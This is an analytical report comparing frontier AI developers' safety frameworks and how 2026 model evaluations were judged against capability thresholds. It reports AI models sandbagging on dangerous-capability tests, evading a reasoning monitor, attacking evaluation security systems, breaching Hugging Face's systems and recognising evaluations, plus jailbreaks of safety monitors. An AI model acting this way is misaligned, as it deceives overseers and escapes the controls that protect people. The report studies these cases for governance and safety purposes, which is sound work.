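The laboratory then applied these lines to recent models from several developers in seven areas, including persuasion, self-replication, strategic deception and collusion between models (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2025). No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. These results are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

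### The frameworks compared

The table gives the strictest consequence each framework attaches to a capability at any level. Most frameworks with a development gate also have a deployment gate, often at a lower level. The last column uses the areas the Shanghai laboratory tested in 2025.

| Capability | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
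|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Development gate | Deployment gate | Deployment gate | Development gate | Development gate | Deployment gate | Deployment gate | Development gate |
| Nuclear and radiological | Report-only | Deployment gate | Absent | Report-only | Development gate | Deployment gate | Deployment gate | Absent |
| Cyber | Development gate | Deployment gate | Absent | Development gate | Development gate | Deployment gate | Deployment gate | Development gate |
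| AI research | Development gate | Deployment gate | Development gate (conditional) | Development gate | Development gate | Deployment gate | Absent | Development gate |
| Manipulation | Report-only | Deployment gate | Absent | Absent | Development gate | Absent | Absent | Development gate |
| Autonomous replication | Report-only | Absent | Absent | Report-only | Development gate | Absent | Absent | Development gate |
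| Deception or sandbagging | Report-only | Lighter review | Report-only | Development gate | Development gate | Absent | Deployment gate | Development gate |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Anthropic's biological gate depends on its promise to keep its ASL-3 protections, and its AI research gate on what competitors are doing. OpenAI's entry for deception and sandbagging is report-only, although evidence of either can make its other gates stricter.

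Microsoft doesn't list autonomous replication separately. A model that copied itself to escape shutdown would fit Microsoft's definition of loss of control, so the table lists replication there. Meta has no manipulation category, but its cyber rules cover very large-scale fraud and scams, which partly depend on manipulating victims.

Microsoft promises to pause only when it decides that it can't mitigate a risk, though the promise covers every tracked capability, which makes its column look the strictest. At OpenAI, reaching the Critical threshold is enough to halt development until the company has specified the necessary safeguards. A company with fewer development gates can therefore still be more likely to stop.

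### Why companies agree about biology

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that most biological thresholds were slight variations on the question of whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

The agreement makes sense because the threat model is unusually clear. Developers can also test part of it long before anyone attempts an attack, using an uplift study that compares people with and without access to the model.

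The companies differ on what counts as "other available resources". OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Amazon asks whether a model adds anything beyond other publicly available research and tools. Microsoft compares it with everything currently available, including models whose weights are public.

If another company had already published the weights of a model as capable as the hypothetical Linden, Linden would still reach OpenAI's High threshold, because OpenAI compares models with the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares models with what is available now, so it could conclude that Linden adds nothing material and has not crossed its threshold. This difference will matter more as open models improve, even if no company changes the wording of its thresholds.

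The frameworks agree less about skill levels. The 2025 version of Microsoft's framework, which METR quotes, rated a model high if it gave someone with a science education meaningful help with a known CBRN weapon, and critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI has no separate threshold for helping people with so little training. The same behaviour could therefore be critical at Microsoft and only High at OpenAI.

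The division over nuclear weapons probably matters less than it appears to in the table. Meta argues that the main obstacle is access to materials, not the expert information a model could provide. OpenAI also cites physical barriers, along with the classified expertise a builder would need. Most companies that would block a release over nuclear capabilities do so because they treat CBRN weapons as a single category. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns people with low to medium resources, who would struggle to obtain fissile material even with a model's help. Under a threshold like that, nuclear capabilities may rarely block a release on their own, although radiological weapons need less specialised material.

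### Why the rows on autonomy differ so much

The companies differ most on replication and deception, where methods of testing are newer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls threats from advanced autonomous behaviour novel and says methods of assessing them are still evolving. It also describes two kinds of threshold that developers use in sequence. The first identifies an ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, and the second determines whether training or deployment is acceptable. A developer that hasn't settled on how to measure the ability will struggle to write the second threshold.

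OpenAI and Meta both cite immature threat models or tests as a reason for not setting a threshold for replication. They reach different conclusions about deception from much the same evidence. OpenAI classifies sandbagging and undermining safeguards as Research Categories, while Meta thinks it can already test for related abilities well enough to block a model.

In one of Meta's tests, a model receives a main task and a second task with a conflicting aim. Testers first check whether it can do both without performing much worse on the main task. If it can, they run harder versions to see whether it can identify a monitoring system and then deceive or disable it undetected.

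The test is limited because staff have to get the model to show an ability that it might hide. Meta partly allows for this by treating a model as capable of evasion unless the company can rule that out. This makes the gate stricter, but it also gives Meta's staff wide discretion because they decide how much doubt is reasonable.

AI research is easier to observe, since developers can watch their own work speed up. Meta also has an outside measure, and would regard progress as substantially faster than in the past if models reached the top of new benchmarks within six months of their release. This would have to happen in several fields, for at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field within 18 months. The measure is simple to check, but easier benchmarks would make progress appear to accelerate, and harder ones would hide a real acceleration.

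### Should the power to manipulate people block a release?

Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework. A model reached the critical level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-level solutions. It pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for standards and laws on labelling AI-generated content.

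Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework as a whole divided safety experts. Some praised its clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were concerned. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi rejected the argument about persuasion. He accepted that society has to respond to many of the problems but didn't think this relieved OpenAI of its responsibility.

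Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 because it believes people could misuse a highly manipulative model to cause large-scale harm. It calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree on more than their decisions suggest. OpenAI emphasises society's responses, and Google DeepMind cites social defences and the slow pace of harm when it argues against very costly security for model weights. Under OpenAI's criteria, slow harm that people can remedy is a reason not to track a capability at all. Meta has a similar criterion and leaves gradual harms to its other safety processes.

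Experiments can test part of this disagreement. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people in the United States hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding ties, when it had these details. The researchers found no significant difference between GPT-4 and people when it didn't have them.

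*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants talked with a model, and the researchers compared their later opinions with those of a control group. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Personalization and model size mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

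These results suggest that persuasion can be measured. Researchers can compare models in controlled experiments and check whether the effect lasts, so a developer could set a threshold for opinion change.

The experiments provide much less evidence of severe harm. Participants had agreed to take part and paid attention to the model, while a voter outside an experiment can ignore it and will hear from the other side. A changed answer on a political issue also falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind's threshold requires changes in behaviour as well as belief in high-stakes situations, which neither experiment tested.

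The larger experiments also raise doubts about how much a company would achieve by holding back a frontier model. If special training matters more than a model's size, a political campaign might get most of the benefit from a small open model that it trained itself. That possibility supports OpenAI's view that much of the response has to come from society, but it also limits the value of OpenAI's monitoring, which can't detect misuse of another developer's model.

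On this evidence, OpenAI's decision not to block releases over persuasion is defensible, but leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories is harder to justify. Those categories exist for capabilities that fail the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. thezvi reported that OpenAI's o3 model assessed the company's argument and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a Research Category.

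OpenAI does include harmful manipulation in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, among the risks it must address under European and Californian rules. That document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which may explain the different treatment. But the company sets no risk levels for manipulation there either. It calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after deployment may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can show how people really use a model, which an experiment can't. Because it starts after release, it can limit the damage but can't prevent the first harmful campaign.

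### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

Six of the seven companies in the table can block a release because of a model's hacking skills. Anthropic is the exception, since none of its four thresholds is about cyberattacks.

In 2024, Anthropic said that one reason it hadn't set a cyber threshold was that cyber capabilities also help defenders. The argument is persuasive because the skill that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets the software's owner fix it. A protocol for making a pathogen has fewer defensive uses. If Anthropic held back a capable model and its competitors didn't, its customers might have weaker defences against attackers who used the competing models.

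The other companies accept much of this argument but still set thresholds. When a model reaches Meta's threshold for capabilities that help both attackers and defenders, staff study how it would affect each group, given their money, motivation and skill. Meta then considers giving access to defenders such as major software companies and widely used open-source projects. It also retests the model with protections such as classifiers, identity checks and rate limits.

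Google DeepMind counts on automated defence when it recommends less costly security. In both cases, the benefits for defenders affect which safeguards the company chooses, but the company still has to decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

A better argument for Anthropic's position is that nobody knows where to draw the line. Suppose a model helps a computer science student find a valuable new flaw in popular software and build a tool that exploits it automatically. An expert team would have needed a week to find the flaw. The model might cross Amazon's threshold, which concerns people with moderate skill. It would not meet Meta's scenario for newly discovered vulnerabilities, which requires flaws that would take expert teams at least a month to find. OpenAI's answer would depend on whether the model had removed a bottleneck to large-scale attacks.

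These differences show that cyber thresholds are partly arbitrary. Biological thresholds are too, yet Anthropic sets them, so the companies' definitions of severe harm may better explain why it doesn't set cyber ones. OpenAI counts economic damage as severe harm even if nobody dies, and a cyberattack could plausibly cause that. Fewer cyberattacks would reach the scale of Anthropic's examples of catastrophe, although a successful attack on several countries' power grids might.

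Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers some of the gap, since it could apply to a model that used its hacking skills against Anthropic while working inside the company. It doesn't cover a customer asking the model to hack into a hospital's computers.

A written threshold matters most when test results arrive suddenly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It had seen the results over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI already had a published definition of Critical and a rule for that level, so outsiders could compare its next steps with its promises.

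Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, although no cyber threshold in its policy required this. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the policy how skilled the next model would have to be for Anthropic to restrict it in the same way, or what would persuade the company to lift the restriction.

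## How does a company decide that a threshold has been crossed?

Even when a company publishes a threshold, people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. A biological threshold might be that a model can help a novice make a known pathogen. No developer can safely let people try this, so staff test the model for the skills a novice lacks and judge whether it supplies enough of them.

### From scores to a judgement

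OpenAI starts with automated tests that it can repeat for every new model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that staff choose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results along with other evidence, including how reliable the tests are. It can conclude that the model has reached one of those levels, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. Deep dives take more resources than the automated tests and help OpenAI check whether those tests measure the right thing.

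The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how much judgement this takes. OpenAI's hypothesis is that one of a novice's main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten know-how for fixing an experiment that has gone wrong. It gave Astra four tests of that skill and based the indicative thresholds on how human experts had performed:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
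|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused many of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether it could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct answers, which gives a cautious upper estimate of Astra's ability. In the third row, Astra passes the threshold only because of this adjustment, which raises its score on the 60-question test from the equivalent of 38 correct answers to 54.

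Three of the four results were above their thresholds, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating Astra as High. It said that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion, and that two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful.

OpenAI has even less to compare a model with when it tests for the Critical threshold in biology. It used four tests of biological design and prediction, each with an indicative threshold, and set three of those thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts. In one test, the model predicts how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. Astra's best score was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. Astra also scored below the thresholds in the other three tests, so OpenAI concluded that the model was not Critical in biology. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and expects to change them.

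### Why a low score proves little

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability. Solving a task shows that the model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with different instructions, different tools or more attempts.

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its test result. If a model succeeds at a simulated break-in once in every ten attempts, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. OpenAI gives its models 16 attempts at each simulated network attack and counts one success as a pass, which makes sense if a real attacker could keep trying. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its early tests hadn't let the model make several attempts and keep the best, or hadn't prompted it to reason step by step.

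A model may also underperform on tests on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

OpenAI later told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. The experiment makes a low score weaker evidence of safety, although it doesn't show that Astra would underperform by choice, because Astra was following instructions.

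Flawed tests can also push scores up. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model worked out from the name of a software variable that only one would.

A company can handle this uncertainty by setting its warning level some margin below the dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in the scale of training. In 2024, the company said that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish this margin, and that nobody on its staff could yet predict such margins with confidence. A company can also treat a model as over the threshold unless staff can show that it is below.

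### Biology in 2025: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic took the second approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It measured how much the model helped people with the steps towards acquiring a biological weapon. It also set the model long virology tasks, had experts probe it, and tested whether it could evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the model had advised novices more effectively than earlier models had.

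These results did not establish that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule it out, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. Under the burden of proof Anthropic had adopted in 2024, this uncertainty was enough to call for those safeguards. The company later released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 under the same standard.

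In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with a browser and other tools. It was OpenAI's first release at High biological capability, and OpenAI added two layers of automated monitoring. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model checked them for dangerous content.

OpenAI continues to treat its newer models as High in biology, even when the evidence is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex did better than the median expert at troubleshooting virology experiments but worse at finding errors in published protocols. In practice, each new model gets the same rating unless OpenAI has good evidence to remove it.

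### Cybersecurity in 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex

In November 2025, OpenAI decided that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it expected a model to cross that threshold soon. Three months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as the first to do so.

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each one required three skills. It chose a test for each skill:

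| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced ways to exploit software | Professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| Working consistently | Attacks on real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Carrying out a whole attack | 15 scenarios on simulated networks | 8 passed | 12 passed |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for High. But on the test OpenAI links to consistency, the two models' scores differed by only three percentage points, or about three attempts out of 102. The results on the simulated networks are clearer evidence of a change. In one scenario, the new model detected that a server was running modified software, found a copy, worked out how it functioned and broke in. Earlier models had needed specific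 memory addresses from the testers.

OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The simulated networks were tidier than real ones and had no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but was treating it as High because it could not rule this out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded more certain on X, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

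The outside evidence was mixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking skills, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its challenges in planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, but succeeded 86% of the time on simpler simulated network attacks. On those simpler attacks, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 68% and GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High, scored 100%. The comparison isn't exact, because Irregular used different supporting software for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the more cautious one.

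The rating meant that OpenAI needed safeguards against misuse before release. It monitored conversations for dangerous requests, sent some risky traffic to a less capable model, and required frequent users of advanced hacking features to verify their identity.

OpenAI then had to decide whether these safeguards were good enough. Its testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor and found six jailbreaks that worked on every request in a set of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, needed about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on 78% of such requests, given up to 200 attempts. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that it could still detect and ban the people who used them, and that it would fix new ones quickly.

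OpenAI was therefore more cautious in judging the model than in judging its safeguards, because it acted on the possibility that the model was dangerous but accepted safeguards it knew might fail.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind can combine test results with expert opinion in its alert thresholds. If AI progress speeds up, it may test more often or move the thresholds to preserve its safety margin. It checks updated versions of a model after the later stages of training to decide whether they need another full assessment. Staff look at each version's size, origins and general benchmark scores, and may run a shorter set of the dangerous-capability tests.

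At Google DeepMind, an alert leads to further analysis, while a similar warning at OpenAI can lead directly to a High rating. When Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the critical level. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed all of OpenAI's warning thresholds, OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI's approach is safer if the tests underestimate models. Google DeepMind's avoids restricting a model over a false alarm, but it depends more on the quality of the follow-up analysis, which the company says will often be partly subjective.

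Google DeepMind could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was *approaching* the tracked level for stealth. That level is itself defined by what the company cannot rule out, so it is hard to say how much doubt separates a model approaching it from one that has reached it.

### Anthropic's line between known and novel weapons

Anthropic now calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1. It later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same rating and the same protections against chemical and biological misuse.

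CB-2 has been harder to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached it but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. CB-2 concerns such attackers, so the decision depended on whether the model could replace the rare specialist they would need or only help them significantly.

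Automated tests can't easily measure that difference. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the same decision about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and found that it came mostly from exercises in which people tried to get useful help from the model. The model failed to provide sound strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. According to MCNAIR, Anthropic had apparently last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May.

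People who work with a model on a realistic problem can notice weaknesses that a multiple-choice test would miss. But these studies are slow, and their results depend on how skilled the participants are at getting help from a model. A failure also gives only a lower bound on what people can do with the model, because a better-funded team with more time might succeed.

In 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it was unsure whether the model had crossed a threshold. In 2026, however, it decided that Mythos 5 was below the next threshold despite having serious doubts.

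### What it costs to act on doubt

Companies have good reason to treat a model as dangerous when nobody can rule it out, because a proper laboratory study takes time and they release models every few months. Wrongly rating a model High takes useful features away from some customers, which is less serious than the deaths that could result if staff wrongly rate it below High.

The safeguards do inconvenience customers, though. OpenAI tested its cyber monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on deliberately difficult examples. Only 24% of the model responses and 37% of the user prompts that the monitor flagged were in the risky categories it was meant to catch. OpenAI accepted this many false alarms because it wanted to miss as few dangerous conversations as possible. Security professionals are especially likely to run into such filters because they have good reasons to ask about attacks. OpenAI also noted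 that false alarms create more work for reviewers and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

The ratings also become less informative. ChatGPT agent and Astra both count as High in biology, although OpenAI released them more than a year apart. An outsider can't tell from the rating how much more dangerous the newer model's help could be, or whether either model could guide a novice to a weapon. If OpenAI rated another model High on similar evidence and put safeguards in place, it would have little commercial reason to pay for a study that might show they were necessary.

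It is also easier for a company to act as a precaution when the consequences are mild. At OpenAI, a High rating may only delay a release, while a Critical one halts development, so it is more tempting to ask for proof before giving a Critical rating. Even so, OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August 2026 before it was sure that the model was Critical in cybersecurity.

Anthropic has sometimes acted without first deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the AI research threshold. This produced much of the evidence that Anthropic would have needed to provide if it had decided that a model had crossed the threshold, without requiring it to argue over exactly where the threshold lay.

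### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need safeguards against misalignment?

OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex led to a dispute about what the rating required. The Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment. It alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law, as Fortune (2026) reported.

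OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is one of OpenAI's Research Categories, so on this reading, whether the safeguards were mandatory depended partly on a capability that OpenAI only studied.

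The framework mentions autonomy when describing the risk but not when listing the safeguards, so its wording partly supports each side. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the safeguard should apply only when that risk exists. But it published this clarification in the system card for the model in question, which made the change look convenient.

OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of internal coding models for five months, and it believed the results showed that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low tendency towards misaligned behaviour. However, the monitoring took place after the model had acted, so it could not prevent harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. OpenAI's defence therefore depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy.

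The evidence on that point was thin. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had the necessary autonomy, but also that it had no robust tests or thresholds for autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The model failed all of Irregular's multi-stage challenges, which suggests that its autonomy was limited. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.

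OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model could automate a whole attack. Its definition of long-range autonomy uses almost the same example, a cyberattack that a model carries out without human direction, so it's hard to see how OpenAI could be confident that the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI's reading of the framework is plausible, but applying its precautionary standard to both capabilities would probably have required the safeguards anyway.

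The question came up again in July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. In September, OpenAI said its framework required safeguards for internal use of Astra because of both the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously. That wording is consistent with OpenAI's reading of the rule, but this time it accepted that both conditions applied.

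### Has AI research crossed a threshold?

Giving a model a set of tasks can't show whether Anthropic's doubling test has been met, because the test concerns the overall pace of AI progress and how much of it comes from automation.

In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold. The model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and Anthropic saw no dramatic acceleration of research it could attribute to AI. When the company declared the threshold met in November, it had not identified a released model that had crossed it. This is expected of a test that measures the pace of research, but it makes the finding hard for outsiders to reproduce because most of the evidence is inside the company.

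OpenAI relies more on tests of individual models. In September 2026, it found that Astra was below the High level in AI self-improvement. One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to fixing 32 of them, which was below the indicative threshold.

Three days after publishing that finding, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had judged its success by its own metrics.

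The two statements can both be true. OpenAI's High threshold refers to a mid-career engineer, a higher standard than an intern. Agents also still need supervision. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A day of an agent's activity may therefore be worth much less than a day of an engineer's work, and OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not increase as fast as its usage figures.

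Still, the High threshold is about a model's effect on researchers, and data on how researchers work is more direct evidence of that effect than a debugging test. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how the intern related to the threshold. The finding that Astra was below High would be more convincing if the company had presented the usage data alongside the test scores.

One of OpenAI's earlier tests in this area was also flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI ruled out a High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex based partly on a test of 20 research and engineering problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. It later retired the test because some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. Unsolvable problems lower every model's score, which made a finding of "not High" more likely.

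A mistake about whether Astra had reached High in self-improvement would have few immediate effects on the model. That rating requires only security controls, which OpenAI already had to provide because of Astra's other ratings. The greater harm would be losing time to prepare for Critical.

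## When a model was held back, was a listed threshold the reason?

In 2026, OpenAI stopped or delayed work on several models, and Anthropic limited the release of one. Only the first of the five cases below began with a capability threshold in a published framework. In most of the others, the company acted in response to something a model had done.

| Case | What the company stopped | Stated reason | Did a framework rule require it? |
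|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, August 2026 | Some development, and release until September | Possible Critical cyber capability | Yes, though OpenAI did not halt all development |
| OpenAI's training, July and August 2026 | Two weeks of training for its latest models, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | Not clearly, except for Astra from 7 August |
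| OpenAI's training, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Arguably, for models rated Critical |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Public release | It did not stay within the scope of its tasks | Arguably, if it was Critical |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | General release | Its hacking skills | No |

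Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards once a model reaches High or Critical capability. A failed safeguard can then block the model even if its capabilities haven't changed. The framework could therefore have required OpenAI to stop in some cases where the company gave a different reason.

### Astra: from a warning to a Critical rating

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, but it had not yet given the model that rating. Help Net Security pointed out in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* that the assessment was preliminary. OpenAI still said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

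OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and better protection for its weights. The company also began to monitor all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), part of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements by 18 August and continued, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. The company prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the new environments. That was sensible, although version 2 lacks the 2023 framework's exception for work that makes a model safer.

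On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen these flaws in training, and so built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and combined them into working attacks.

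This evidence is more direct than the evidence for GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating in February. OpenAI tested that model for separate skills an attacker would need, whereas Astra did much of what the Critical definition describes. But the definition refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few, so the rating still required some judgement.

OpenAI published Astra's system card and began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It limited the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow or stop other customers' legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

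### How good were Astra's safeguards?

OpenAI said its safeguards for a model this skilled had to address both malicious users and harmful actions the model took on its own. A misbehaving model is also dangerous inside the company, so the protections against it had to work during development as well as after release.

OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra didn't refuse them all, OpenAI also uses classifiers and investigates suspicious use afterward. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

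To test Astra's behaviour, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

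These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the first test around a failure it already knew about, so it provides little evidence about new kinds of failure. Astra may also have behaved well only because it realised it was being tested. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning this in its reasoning.

OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. That is the standard in version 2, but the company didn't say what results would have failed it. An outsider can see that 91.5% is better than 59% but can't tell whether OpenAI would have held Astra back at 80%.

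### Did OpenAI halt development?

Astra was the first test of version 2's rule that OpenAI must halt development of a model at Critical until it has specified the necessary safeguards. Whether OpenAI obeyed the rule depends on when Astra reached the threshold. If a model counts as Critical when OpenAI is unsure whether it has reached that level, as GPT-5.3-Codex counted as High, OpenAI had to halt development from 7 August. It paused much of the work on Astra but continued the rest. OpenAI could argue that the security controls it listed on 7 August met the requirement to specify safeguards, so the duty to halt ended that same day.

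If only a confirmed rating counts, the duty began on 1 September. But in the post confirming the rating, OpenAI also described the necessary safeguards and said they were good enough for release. On 28 August, it had already restarted its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. On this reading, the rule caused no lasting pause either.

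OpenAI may still have served the rule's purpose. It stopped the work that did not meet its new security requirements, and a complete halt would also have stopped the training that made Astra less likely to break rules. The rule's wording suggests that development stops, the company publishes a standard, and development then resumes. Instead, OpenAI decided job by job what could continue, and outsiders learned the details afterwards.

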